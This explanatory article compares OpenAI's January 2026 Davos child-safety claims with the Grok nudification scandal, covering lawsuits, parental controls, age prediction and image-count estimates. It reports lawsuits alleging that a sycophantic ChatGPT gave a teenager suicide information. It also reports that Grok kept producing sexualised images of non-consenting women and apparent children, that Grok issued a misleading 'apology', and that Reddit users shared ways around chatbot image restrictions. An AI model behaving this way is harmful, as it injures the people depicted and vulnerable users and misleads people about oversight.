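# OpenAI's child-safety message at Davos in January 2026 and the Grok image scandal

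## OpenAI's record on child safety before January 2026

In January 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's Chief Global Affairs Officer, told an Indian business outlet at the World Economic Forum in Davos that child safety was a major priority for the company. Governments were then investigating a competitor, xAI, because its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real women and children. The weight Lehane's message deserved depends partly on what OpenAI had already done, mostly in the last five months of 2025.

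OpenAI is an American company best known for ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026. People use it for schoolwork, writing and programming, and to talk about their private lives. Elon Musk, an estranged co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. xAI makes Grok and has owned the social network X, formerly Twitter, since March 2025. X users can post a photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok replies publicly with the new image. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it.

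Lehane specializes in political crisis management. He held several posts in the Clinton administration and ran policy and communications at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021, according to the Aspen Security Forum's biography *Chris Lehane*. The journalist Issie Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, adds that he set up Fairshake, the fund the crypto industry used to fight unfriendly candidates in the 2024 US elections, and that he co-wrote a 2012 book on damage control called *Masters of Disaster*. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 and was running its global policy by that August. This background is a reason to check what he said in Davos against the company's conduct, though it doesn't make his statements untrue.

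"Child safety" covers two problems that need different remedies. Child users can be harmed by what an AI product tells them or draws them into. Depicted children are those whose likeness appears in what an AI product makes, and they may never have used one. Estimating the ages of ChatGPT's users does not help a girl whose classmate uploads her photo elsewhere, and a boy who talks to a chatbot about suicide is not protected by a filter against sexual images of minors.

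Nudification means using AI to alter a photo of a real person so that they appear undressed or nearly so. The result is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's agreement. If the person is a child, the image may also count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated images where the law covers them.

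### The lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Most of the pressure on OpenAI in 2025 concerned child users. On 26 August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over their son Adam's death by suicide in April at age 16. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) contains seven claims: defective design and failure to warn, each argued as both strict product liability and negligence; breach of California's unfair competition law; wrongful death; and a survival action, which is a claim Adam could have brought had he lived. To win the strict liability claims, the parents must prove that the product was defective or lacked a proper warning and that this caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless.

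The parents allege that ChatGPT turned from a homework aid into a "confidant and therapist" and gave Adam information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI could have detected and stopped such conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they point out the company already used the same kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

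In its court response on 25 November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reported. It also cited his own statements to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the parents had quoted the chats selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore could not check either account at the time. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline repeatedly and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI had conceded, about its systems in general rather than this death, that they at times "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations," according to a statement quoted in ABA Journal's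 *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

Lapowsky reports that OpenAI's lawyers asked for the mental health records of the extended Raine family and for any guest lists from Adam's memorial service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, saw the requests as an attempt to make the litigation unbearable. OpenAI denies that Lehane has any part in its legal strategy in the case, and Edelson has no evidence that Lehane was behind the requests.

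Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide, according to *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. All of these allegations were still disputed and unproven when Lehane spoke in Davos. OpenAI wrote that the court joined a number of these cases into a single California proceeding in 2026, with more expected.

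On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, and their effect on children who come to trust them (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). It ordered seven companies to provide information: OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap and Character Technologies. The FTC asked how they tested for harm before and after release, enforced their age limits and made money from users' engagement.

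The FTC used its power to carry out broad studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose," so its order to OpenAI implied no finding against the company. The questions in the announcement concern children who talk to chatbots, and the FTC did not single out images of children, although xAI was on its list four months before the Grok scandal peaked.

### Protections for teenagers who use ChatGPT

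OpenAI announced parental controls in early September, soon after the Raines sued, and introduced them on 29 September. It developed them with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates entertainment and technology for families, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). The company also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The mechanism, which OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) sets out, starts with an invitation. A parent asks a teenager of 13 or over to link accounts, or the teenager asks the parent. Once both have agreed, ChatGPT automatically cuts back graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay on the teenager's account. The parent can switch this filter off and the teenager cannot. A parent can also:

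- set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable
- turn off voice conversations, image generation or the chatbot's memory of earlier chats
- keep the teenager's conversations out of the training of future models.

If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone alert. OpenAI accepted that some of these warnings would be false alarms, but judged that better than not warning parents.

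However, parents cannot read the conversations, and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is then notified, as Thurrott pointed out. The controls therefore work only if the teenager accepts the link and keeps it, and a teenager in serious trouble might well refuse or remove it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called them "a good starting point" and "just one piece of the puzzle." OpenAI warned that a determined user could get around its guardrails.

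OpenAI also applied teen protections to users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up, but this relied on users telling the truth. To address this, it proposed age prediction, which uses an account's behaviour and details to estimate whether its user is probably under 18. Altman announced the plan on 16 September, before the parental controls were released. Users who say they are under 18, or who the system estimates are under 18, get a restricted version of ChatGPT called the under-18 experience. Age verification is a separate step that checks a person's age using evidence such as a selfie or an identity document.

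Altman (2025) described three conflicting principles in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wanted conversations with AI to have something like the legal protection of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He wanted adults to be free to use ChatGPT as they liked within broad limits. For teenagers, he wrote, OpenAI would put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide with them, even in a story. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. When OpenAI released parental controls two weeks later, it was still working out when and how to involve the police or emergency services.

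Age prediction can miss a minor by classing a user under 18 as an adult, or wrongly flag an adult by placing them in the under-18 experience. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle, and promised to default to the under-18 experience whenever it was unsure. This default means fewer missed minors but more wrongly flagged adults, who would then have to prove their age. Altman acknowledged that asking for identity documents in some cases or countries would reduce adults' privacy, but he thought the tradeoff was justified.

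For the rest of the autumn, OpenAI mainly sought advice and wrote policy. In October it set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. In November it published its Teen Safety Blueprint, which set out how it thought companies and lawmakers should approach AI for teenagers. On 18 December it added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the written rules for how it wants its models to behave. The principles cover users aged 13 to 17 and commit ChatGPT to putting teen safety first even where that conflicts with other goals, steering teenagers towards relationships and help offline, treating them neither as small children nor as adults, and being clear about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

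OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the principles as "our intended model behavior" but gives no figures on how often ChatGPT followed them, so their effect in practice is hard to judge. They also did little for teenagers whom OpenAI took for adults. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had working parental controls and detailed guidance on how ChatGPT should treat teenagers, but age prediction, its means of finding teenagers who had not identified themselves, was still in the early stages of its rollout.

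### Measures against child sexual abuse material

OpenAI had a separate, longer-standing set of measures to protect children from being depicted in sexual material, which it described in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). It bans the use of its services to sexualise anyone under 18, whether or not the material is made with AI, and applies the same rule to outside developers who build on its models. It removes child sexual abuse material from training data so that models are less likely to learn to produce it. When a user uploads a file, software compares the file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known abuse images. This catches only images that have already been catalogued, so OpenAI also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, to spot new ones. Other classifiers look for suspicious requests, and human reviewers examine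 the cases that classifiers flag.

OpenAI said some users uploaded CSAM and asked for detailed descriptions of it, while others tried to get sexual stories about minors by presenting them as fiction. It also argued that because possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States, a company may not test its own model by trying to make it produce such images. This makes the safeguards against those images hard to test directly.

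US law requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police through its CyberTipline. OpenAI counted 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content for January to June 2025. The figures for the first half of 2024 were 947 reports and 3,252 pieces of content, according to Briefly's excerpt of Maddy Varner's WIRED article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The article put the increase in reports at 80-fold, while the amount of content grew about 23-fold. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026.

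These numbers do not count offenders or victims, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image. It also files supplements when it learns more about a serious case. A rise can come from more abuse, more users or better detection, and the totals alone do not show which. A low count might mean only that a company was not looking for abuse.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists twelve companies that each submitted at least 100 reports, more than half of which lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place. The list includes xAI but not OpenAI, which is some evidence in favour of OpenAI's record on depicted children before the scandal. NCMEC noted that xAI's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

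### Erotica for verified adults

In mid-October 2025, a month after putting teen safety first, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, a planned option that became known as adult mode. This was less of a reversal than many critics thought. Altman's September essay had included the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults," with flirtatious talk as an example, and in February OpenAI had relaxed the Model Spec to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. But Altman's tone had changed. In an August podcast, he had said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar," which might have raised growth or revenue at the expense of its long-term goals.

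One possible explanation for the plan is competition. xAI had already given Grok companion characters, including Ani, a highly sexualised anime figure, and services such as Replika and Character.ai were drawing users who wanted company or romance. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users" and might be trying to hold on to them. Altman instead cited adults' freedom. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits for films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

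Critics mostly doubted that OpenAI could keep children from accessing erotica. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban did not see how the company could "age gate successfully enough" and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT at all. When Nolan asked, OpenAI pointed to the age-prediction system it was building, the under-18 default in doubtful cases, and the option for adults to prove their age. This left unclear whether a "verified" adult would need to show evidence or only be classified as an adult by the age-prediction system. If classification was enough, any minor the system mistook for an adult would have access to erotica.

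The promise of adult mode gave OpenAI a commercial reason to estimate users' ages, in addition to protecting children. OpenAI could not responsibly launch the mode without a way to tell adults from children. The cautious default it had promised in September could now also lose it customers, because adults wrongly flagged as minors would have to prove their age before using the new product.

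## Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 to mid-January 2026

OpenAI's adult mode was still a plan at the end of 2025, but xAI had been offering sexual material for months. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content in its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026). The scandal, however, arose mainly because users could get Grok to alter photos that other people had posted on X.

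Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* (2026) recalls that an investigative report had already shown in May 2025 that Grok was undressing people in photos on request and posting the results publicly. Grok then began to refuse similar requests. xAI therefore had about seven months' notice of this kind of misuse, and some evidence that it could make the chatbot refuse.

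### From the edit button to the paywall

On 29 December, Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the platform with a single click, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). The option was in each picture's menu, and users did not need the consent of whoever had posted it. They could also still ask Grok for an edit in a public reply.

The button was only part of what started the trend. AI Forensics, a Paris-based nonprofit, collected 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, along with 50,000 posts asking Grok for images. In its *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. Of the posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies to someone else's post. Users could get the images with plain requests, without tricking the system.

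One of the first images of children to attract attention also predates the button. On 28 December, Grok posted a picture of two girls, apparently aged between 12 and 16, in sexualised clothing. The chatbot later produced an "apology" saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write the apology, while xAI had been silent for days. The apology is poor evidence of anything xAI was doing, since a chatbot can claim that a review is under way whether or not it is true.

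On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before these posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts probably contributed to the increase, but the edit button was only two days old, so it is hard to say how much of it they caused.

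The women whose photos users altered included actresses, musicians and influencers, as well as apparently ordinary users of X. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, replied to Grok that she did not consent. In an interview quoted in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026), she said that Grok acknowledged this but went on producing images of her that "only got more explicit." One image had her toddler's backpack in the background.

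xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies." X did not deny that the images existed, as Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, noted. Its Safety account said that it removed illegal content, including CSAM, permanently suspended accounts and worked with governments and police where necessary. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it.

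These first responses put the responsibility on users. They did not explain why Grok carried out the requests, and they covered only illegal content. A fake picture of an adult woman in a bikini may humiliate her and still be legal where the person who requested it lives.

xAI also had little commercial reason to hurry. On 6 January it announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, $5 billion more than Musk had sought. The same day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that traffic over the previous four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images.

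On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues give the earlier date, while Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, gives the later one. The difference may be due to time zones. The number of images fell considerably, but Futurism (2026) noted that subscribers could still have Grok undress people in images and that Grok's website still did so for free. Non-paying users could also still alter photos with X's own edit button.

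### Government pressure and the block of 14 January

By then the images had become a problem for X in several countries. The first official reactions, up to 19 January, included these:

- **France:** On 2 January, ministers reported "manifestly illegal" content to prosecutors, who widened an existing investigation of X to include sexual deepfakes.
- **India:** The technology ministry gave X 72 hours from 2 January to remove unlawful content and ordered a review of how the company governed Grok. The deadline passed without any public update from the ministry.
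- **Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines:** Malaysia's communications regulator announced an investigation on 3 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines on 16 January.
- **European Union:** On 5 January, a spokesman for the European Commission called the images illegal and "appalling."
- **United Kingdom:** The communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X urgently and announced a formal investigation on 12 January.
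- **Brazil:** Erika Hilton, a member of parliament, reported X and Grok to federal prosecutors and the data protection authority.
- **United States:** California announced an investigation on 14 January.

Also on 14 January, Musk wrote on X that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* (2026). He added that Grok was programmed to refuse illegal requests and generated images only when users asked. The last point is true, but it is also true of other image generators, including ones that refuse such requests.

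Musk's denial covered only nudity and what he personally knew, so it is compatible with the many images on X of children in bikinis or transparent clothes. But a week earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to stop child sexual abuse online, had reported sexual images of children, including topless pictures of girls, on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only with special software. Its researchers had seen users sharing the images and saying that they had made them with Grok. Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) relies on those users' own account of which tool they had used, so it doesn't prove that Grok made the pictures. It was still a specific public warning about naked images of minors, issued before Musk said he knew of none.

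X announced wider restrictions later that day. They had three parts, which are easy to confuse:

1. The Grok account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied worldwide and to paying subscribers too.
2. X would block users from generating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images were illegal.
3. Only paying subscribers could create or edit any images through the Grok account. X called this an "extra layer of protection," according to Channels Television's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

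The first part dealt most directly with nudification. The second depended on local law, so a user in a country that didn't prohibit sexualised images of this kind could still generate one from a written description. X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and would remove posts containing either.

The block seems to have worked imperfectly. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) mentioned several reports that Grok was still undressing people. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but did put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. X announced the block only on the 14th, so much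 of this drop probably came from the paywall or from unannounced changes.

Grok's separate app and website were a bigger gap, because the new restrictions on editing did not apply there. Users could still make sexual images in private, and AI Forensics reported that these could be far more explicit than anything on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. As of 19 January, the group was still finding Grok Imagine images and videos of people it suspected were minors. It passed them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, which has official status under EU law to flag illegal content.

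Apple and Google could have put pressure on xAI by removing Grok from their app stores. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that their rules prohibit such apps and that they had removed similar nudification apps from other developers. A group of 28 women's organisations and other nonprofits asked them to act. Both companies kept Grok in their stores and did not answer Engadget's questions.

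After X announced its curbs, nine Reuters reporters tested what the Grok chatbot would still produce by asking it for sexualised images of people who, they told it, had not consented. Reuters published the results in *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases where Grok complied, the reporters had also told it that the person was vulnerable or that the image would humiliate them.

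The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. Grok often complied even when the reporters told it about a lack of consent. The reporters designed their requests to resemble real abuse, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary users got such images.

### How many images there were

Early estimates of the scale came from one independent researcher, Genevieve Oh, who analysed the images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours in the first full week of January. Oh counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or edited to undress someone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported that Oh also estimated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

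The two estimates now quoted most, from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), appeared on 22 January, after Lehane had spoken. He could have known when he spoke that the problem was large, but not these totals.

For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, and the other identified sexual images. The journalists checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or about 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The estimate assumes that 31 December and 8 January, which they did not analyse, were similar to the days in between.

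CCDH, a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the people in it looked. It found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, 101 of which appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

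The extrapolation is simple. CCDH's published totals imply that it used a figure of about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X:

- All sexualised images: 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million, or 65% of the total.
- Sexualised images of children: 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300, or 0.5% of the total.

The widely repeated rates of 190 sexualised images a minute and one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds come from averaging these totals over eleven days.

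The second figure is much less precise than the first because it depends on only 101 images, and a different random sample would have contained a somewhat different number. For a small count of rare images, the standard deviation is about the square root of the count, here about 10. A 95% range is roughly two standard deviations either way, or 81 to 121 images in the sample. Multiplying by 231 gives about 19,000 to 28,000 images of children on X. Many reports said "more than 23,000", but the data do not support that number as a minimum, although even 19,000 is a very large number.

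For the 3 million figure, the same kind of calculation gives a margin of only about 30,000 either way. Classifier errors matter more there. Red Hot Cyber reports that the classifier had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged images that belonged in the category) with recall (the share of images in the category that were flagged). CCDH's staff also checked every image of a child by hand to confirm that the person was clearly a minor. This should have removed most false positives, but it could not recover images the classifier had missed, so the count of 101 may be slightly low. The count also excludes cartoon images of children, of which CCDH estimated there were another 9,900.

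The definition is a more serious limit. CCDH counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, sexual fluids, or someone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. That would include a picture of a man in swimming trunks, and presumably Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. CCDH also did not look at the requests behind the images, so, as Engadget pointed out, its estimate does not separate altered photos of real people from images Grok created from a written description. Nobody checked whether the people in the original photos had agreed. The estimate of 3 million therefore covers revealing or sexual images in general, and the number of non-consensual ones must be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

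That number was probably still very high, since almost all the posts mentioning Grok in AI Forensics' data were replies to other people. CCDH also described some images that were far worse than swimwear pictures. One user had Grok edit a schoolgirl's selfie to show her in a bikini, and other images showed women wearing only transparent tape or dental floss.

The available estimates differ in what they counted and when:

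| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% | People in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | Posts over 24 hours | Early January | 85% | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% | Sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% | Sexualised images of anyone, including swimwear |

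The hourly rates are closer together than the percentages. The New York Times total works out at about 8,300 sexualised images an hour and CCDH's at about 11,400, compared with Oh's 6,700. Three analyses with different methods gave rates of the same order of magnitude, which is good reason to believe there were at least a million such images, even if the exact totals are uncertain.

The estimates for children vary more. AI Forensics judged that 2% of the images in its sample showed someone who looked under 18, in some cases under five, but this included children in ordinary clothes. Chan reported that 30 of the 20,000 images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothing, less than a third of CCDH's count from a sample of the same size. These figures do not contradict each other, because AI Forensics' sample was mostly from before the surge and the two groups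 used different categories.

Gilmour reported that CCDH found 29 of the 101 images of children still publicly available in X posts on 15 January, the day after X declared zero tolerance. Even where X had deleted the post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open the image.

### Whether ChatGPT and Gemini allowed the same edits

Other popular chatbots could also alter photos in this way. According to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025), Google released its Nano Banana Pro image model on 20 November, and OpenAI released a new image model on 16 December, during an internal "code red" that Altman had declared over competition from Google and others. Both models were good at making realistic edits to existing photos.

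Just before the Grok surge, WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported that people were using the two companies' chatbots to turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, apparently without the women's consent in most cases. It described a Reddit forum with more than 200,000 followers where users exchanged advice on getting around the chatbots' restrictions. Reddit removed a request and the resulting fake image after WIRED asked about them, and banned the forum. OpenAI's safeguards for people in photos therefore had a known weakness a month before Lehane spoke in Davos.

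However, WIRED called Grok a "notable exception" among the main chatbots because the others did not usually allow sexual images at all. Reuters later gave identical requests to systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and all of them refused and warned against making non-consensual content, Malwarebytes reports. These results suggest that OpenAI's tools blocked straightforward requests that Grok often carried out, but WIRED's reporting shows that some determined users got past the restrictions. OpenAI later fixed another flaw, reported by a security company, that had let ChatGPT produce intimate images, according to CNET's *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery* (2026).

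Unlike earlier nudification tools, Grok also published its images in replies on a large social network, often directly under the photo of the woman concerned, where she and her followers could see them. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said that those earlier tools had never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform." For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more sexualised images than that in an average day, but the comparison is loose because the forum's videos were generally more explicit than a bikini picture and took more work to make.

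Researchers could also count Grok's images because they were published. ChatGPT and Gemini normally show an image only to the person who asked for it, so outside researchers cannot randomly sample their output. There is no estimate for OpenAI to compare with CCDH's 23,000, but that does not mean the number was zero. The same is true of Grok's app and website, which neither CCDH nor the New York Times included in its total.

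## What Lehane said at Davos, and what others said that week

The World Economic Forum's annual meeting opened in Davos on Monday 19 January 2026, five days after X announced its restrictions on Grok. Lehane was there to represent OpenAI in meetings with foreign leaders, according to Lapowsky. Altman did not attend and was reportedly raising money in the Middle East, according to *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, an issue of the journalist Alex Heath's newsletter Sources. On the opening day, Lehane gave an interview to Siddharth Zarabi, group editor of Business Today, and Rajdeep Sardesai, consulting editor of its sister channel India Today TV.

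### The interview and its wording

Business Today published the conversation in parts. Most of what it released on the Monday was about economics: whether AI was a bubble, what it would do to Indian jobs, and how it might enlarge the country's middle class. One video, Business Today's *AI Ethics And Regulation* (2026), was about safety. Its short summary mentions global standards, regulation, "age-appropriate models and parental controls" for children, and the need to adapt AI to local languages and cultures.

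Most readers got the child-safety message from an article published the next morning, Business Today's *WEF Davos 2026* (2026). It covers much the same topics and probably draws on the same conversation. "Safety is foundational for OpenAI," Lehane said. "Child safety is a major priority." He listed four measures the company was introducing: "age verification," "under-18 models," parental controls, and a ban on "companion-style bots" for children.

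Business Today changed this slightly in its opening paragraph, reporting that protecting children was "now a foundational priority." Lehane called safety in general foundational and child safety a major priority, possibly one of several. The word "now" also suggests that child safety had recently become a higher priority for the company, but Lehane doesn't say that in any of his quoted remarks.

The difference is small, but a company can give up a major priority for another one, which it can't do with a foundation. Altman had made a more specific commitment in September, when he wrote that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Lehane didn't say what would give way to child safety, so it is harder to hold OpenAI to his phrase.

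Business Today also made the connection with Grok. Its headline placed Lehane's remark "amid Grok outrage," and the article described the undressed images of women and the sexualised images of apparent minors on X. None of the quotations from Lehane mentions Grok, xAI or Musk. *Why AI Governance Has Become A Global Emergency* (Zarabi, 2026), which introduces the wider interview, lists the global AI race, ethics, misaligned AI behaviour and the concentration of power as topics, but not Grok.

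The subject may still have come up, since the article leaves out the interviewers' questions and Lehane may have been answering one about Grok. He would certainly have known about the scandal. But his published words are a general statement about OpenAI, and the outlet added the contrast with a competitor.

The Indian audience helps explain both the message and the contrast. India's technology ministry had confronted X over Grok earlier that month, so Indian readers had reason to wonder about other American chatbots, and OpenAI had reason to reassure them. Lehane said that OpenAI had grown 2.5-fold in India over the previous year and called the country "one of our most important markets." Business Today wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT free for Indian users in November 2025. In Business Today's *Davos WEF 2026* (2026), Lehane described the offer more narrowly, saying that there would always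 be a free basic model and that OpenAI had also offered more powerful ones free in India.

Lehane told the interviewers that India was "not a testing ground" and that OpenAI had invested heavily in India's languages and cultural contexts. This could be important for child safety, because software that looks for signs of self-harm has to recognise how a teenager would express despair in Hindi or Tamil, and a filter that works well in English may miss it. However, Lehane discussed localisation separately from child safety in his quoted remarks, and he gave no evidence of how well OpenAI's protections for teenagers worked in Indian languages.

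On regulation, Lehane said OpenAI strongly supported global standards and was working with AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, Japan and elsewhere. These institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Lehane didn't name a standard that would protect children.

His message to Americans had a different emphasis. *Special Edition*, a personal essay by Lehane that OpenAI's newsletter carried the same Monday, gave candidates in the 2026 midterm elections a model speech and a list of policies. It recommended "a single national overall AI safety standard," with children's safety built into it, and criticised an approach "a lot like Europe's" for leaving countries behind. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a company can support both national and global standards, and both mentioned child safety. But Lehane emphasised international cooperation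 to the Indian audience and a race with China to the American one, which suggests that he fitted his account of regulation to his listeners.

### Which of the four measures existed

Lehane said that OpenAI was "introducing" all four measures. In fact they were at quite different stages.

Parental controls were the furthest along. OpenAI had released them on 29 September 2025, almost four months before Davos, so "introducing" was, if anything, an understatement. They still depended on a teenager agreeing to link accounts.

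"Under-18 models" is harder to match to a product. The phrase implies that OpenAI had built separate AI models for teenagers, but the company's own descriptions suggest that its usual models follow different rules when the user is under 18. For Better Internet for Kids, a European Union website about children's online safety, OpenAI described its recent work as adding Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec, which it had done on 18 December. OpenAI was also already filtering sensitive content for users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up. Lehane may have been using "models" as shorthand for these measures.

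The term "age verification" was more misleading, because OpenAI was about to release age prediction. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 January, describes verification only as a form of appeal. An adult whom the software has wrongly flagged can regain full access by submitting a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

Suppose a 15-year-old signs up for ChatGPT and claims to be 25. If OpenAI verified every user's age, she would have to provide evidence before using the adult version. Under age prediction, the software uses her false age as one of its signals, and if it classifies her as probably an adult, OpenAI doesn't ask for evidence. OpenAI promised to apply the teenage protections whenever it was unsure, but that doesn't help if the software wrongly gives a high probability that she is an adult. Lehane's words therefore implied a check that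 a minor misclassified in this way would never face.

Lehane probably didn't misspeak, because his essay also called for "requiring that companies verify a user's age." Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, reported the launch of age prediction as a step towards one of these proposals. One of the main objections to age verification is that users must hand over a driver's licence or similar information, and she pointed out that most users don't have to do so with age prediction. OpenAI could reasonably argue that estimating everyone's age and checking only disputed cases is a fair compromise, but this is a different policy from the one Lehane named.

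Even the law OpenAI was promoting in California would have required less than Lehane implied. On 9 January, OpenAI had joined Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that helped develop its parental controls, in backing a ballot measure on children and AI. Common Sense Media (2026) described the measure's requirement as "age assurance," which covers both estimating and verifying age, and CalMatters (2026) reported that developers would have to estimate a user's age range.

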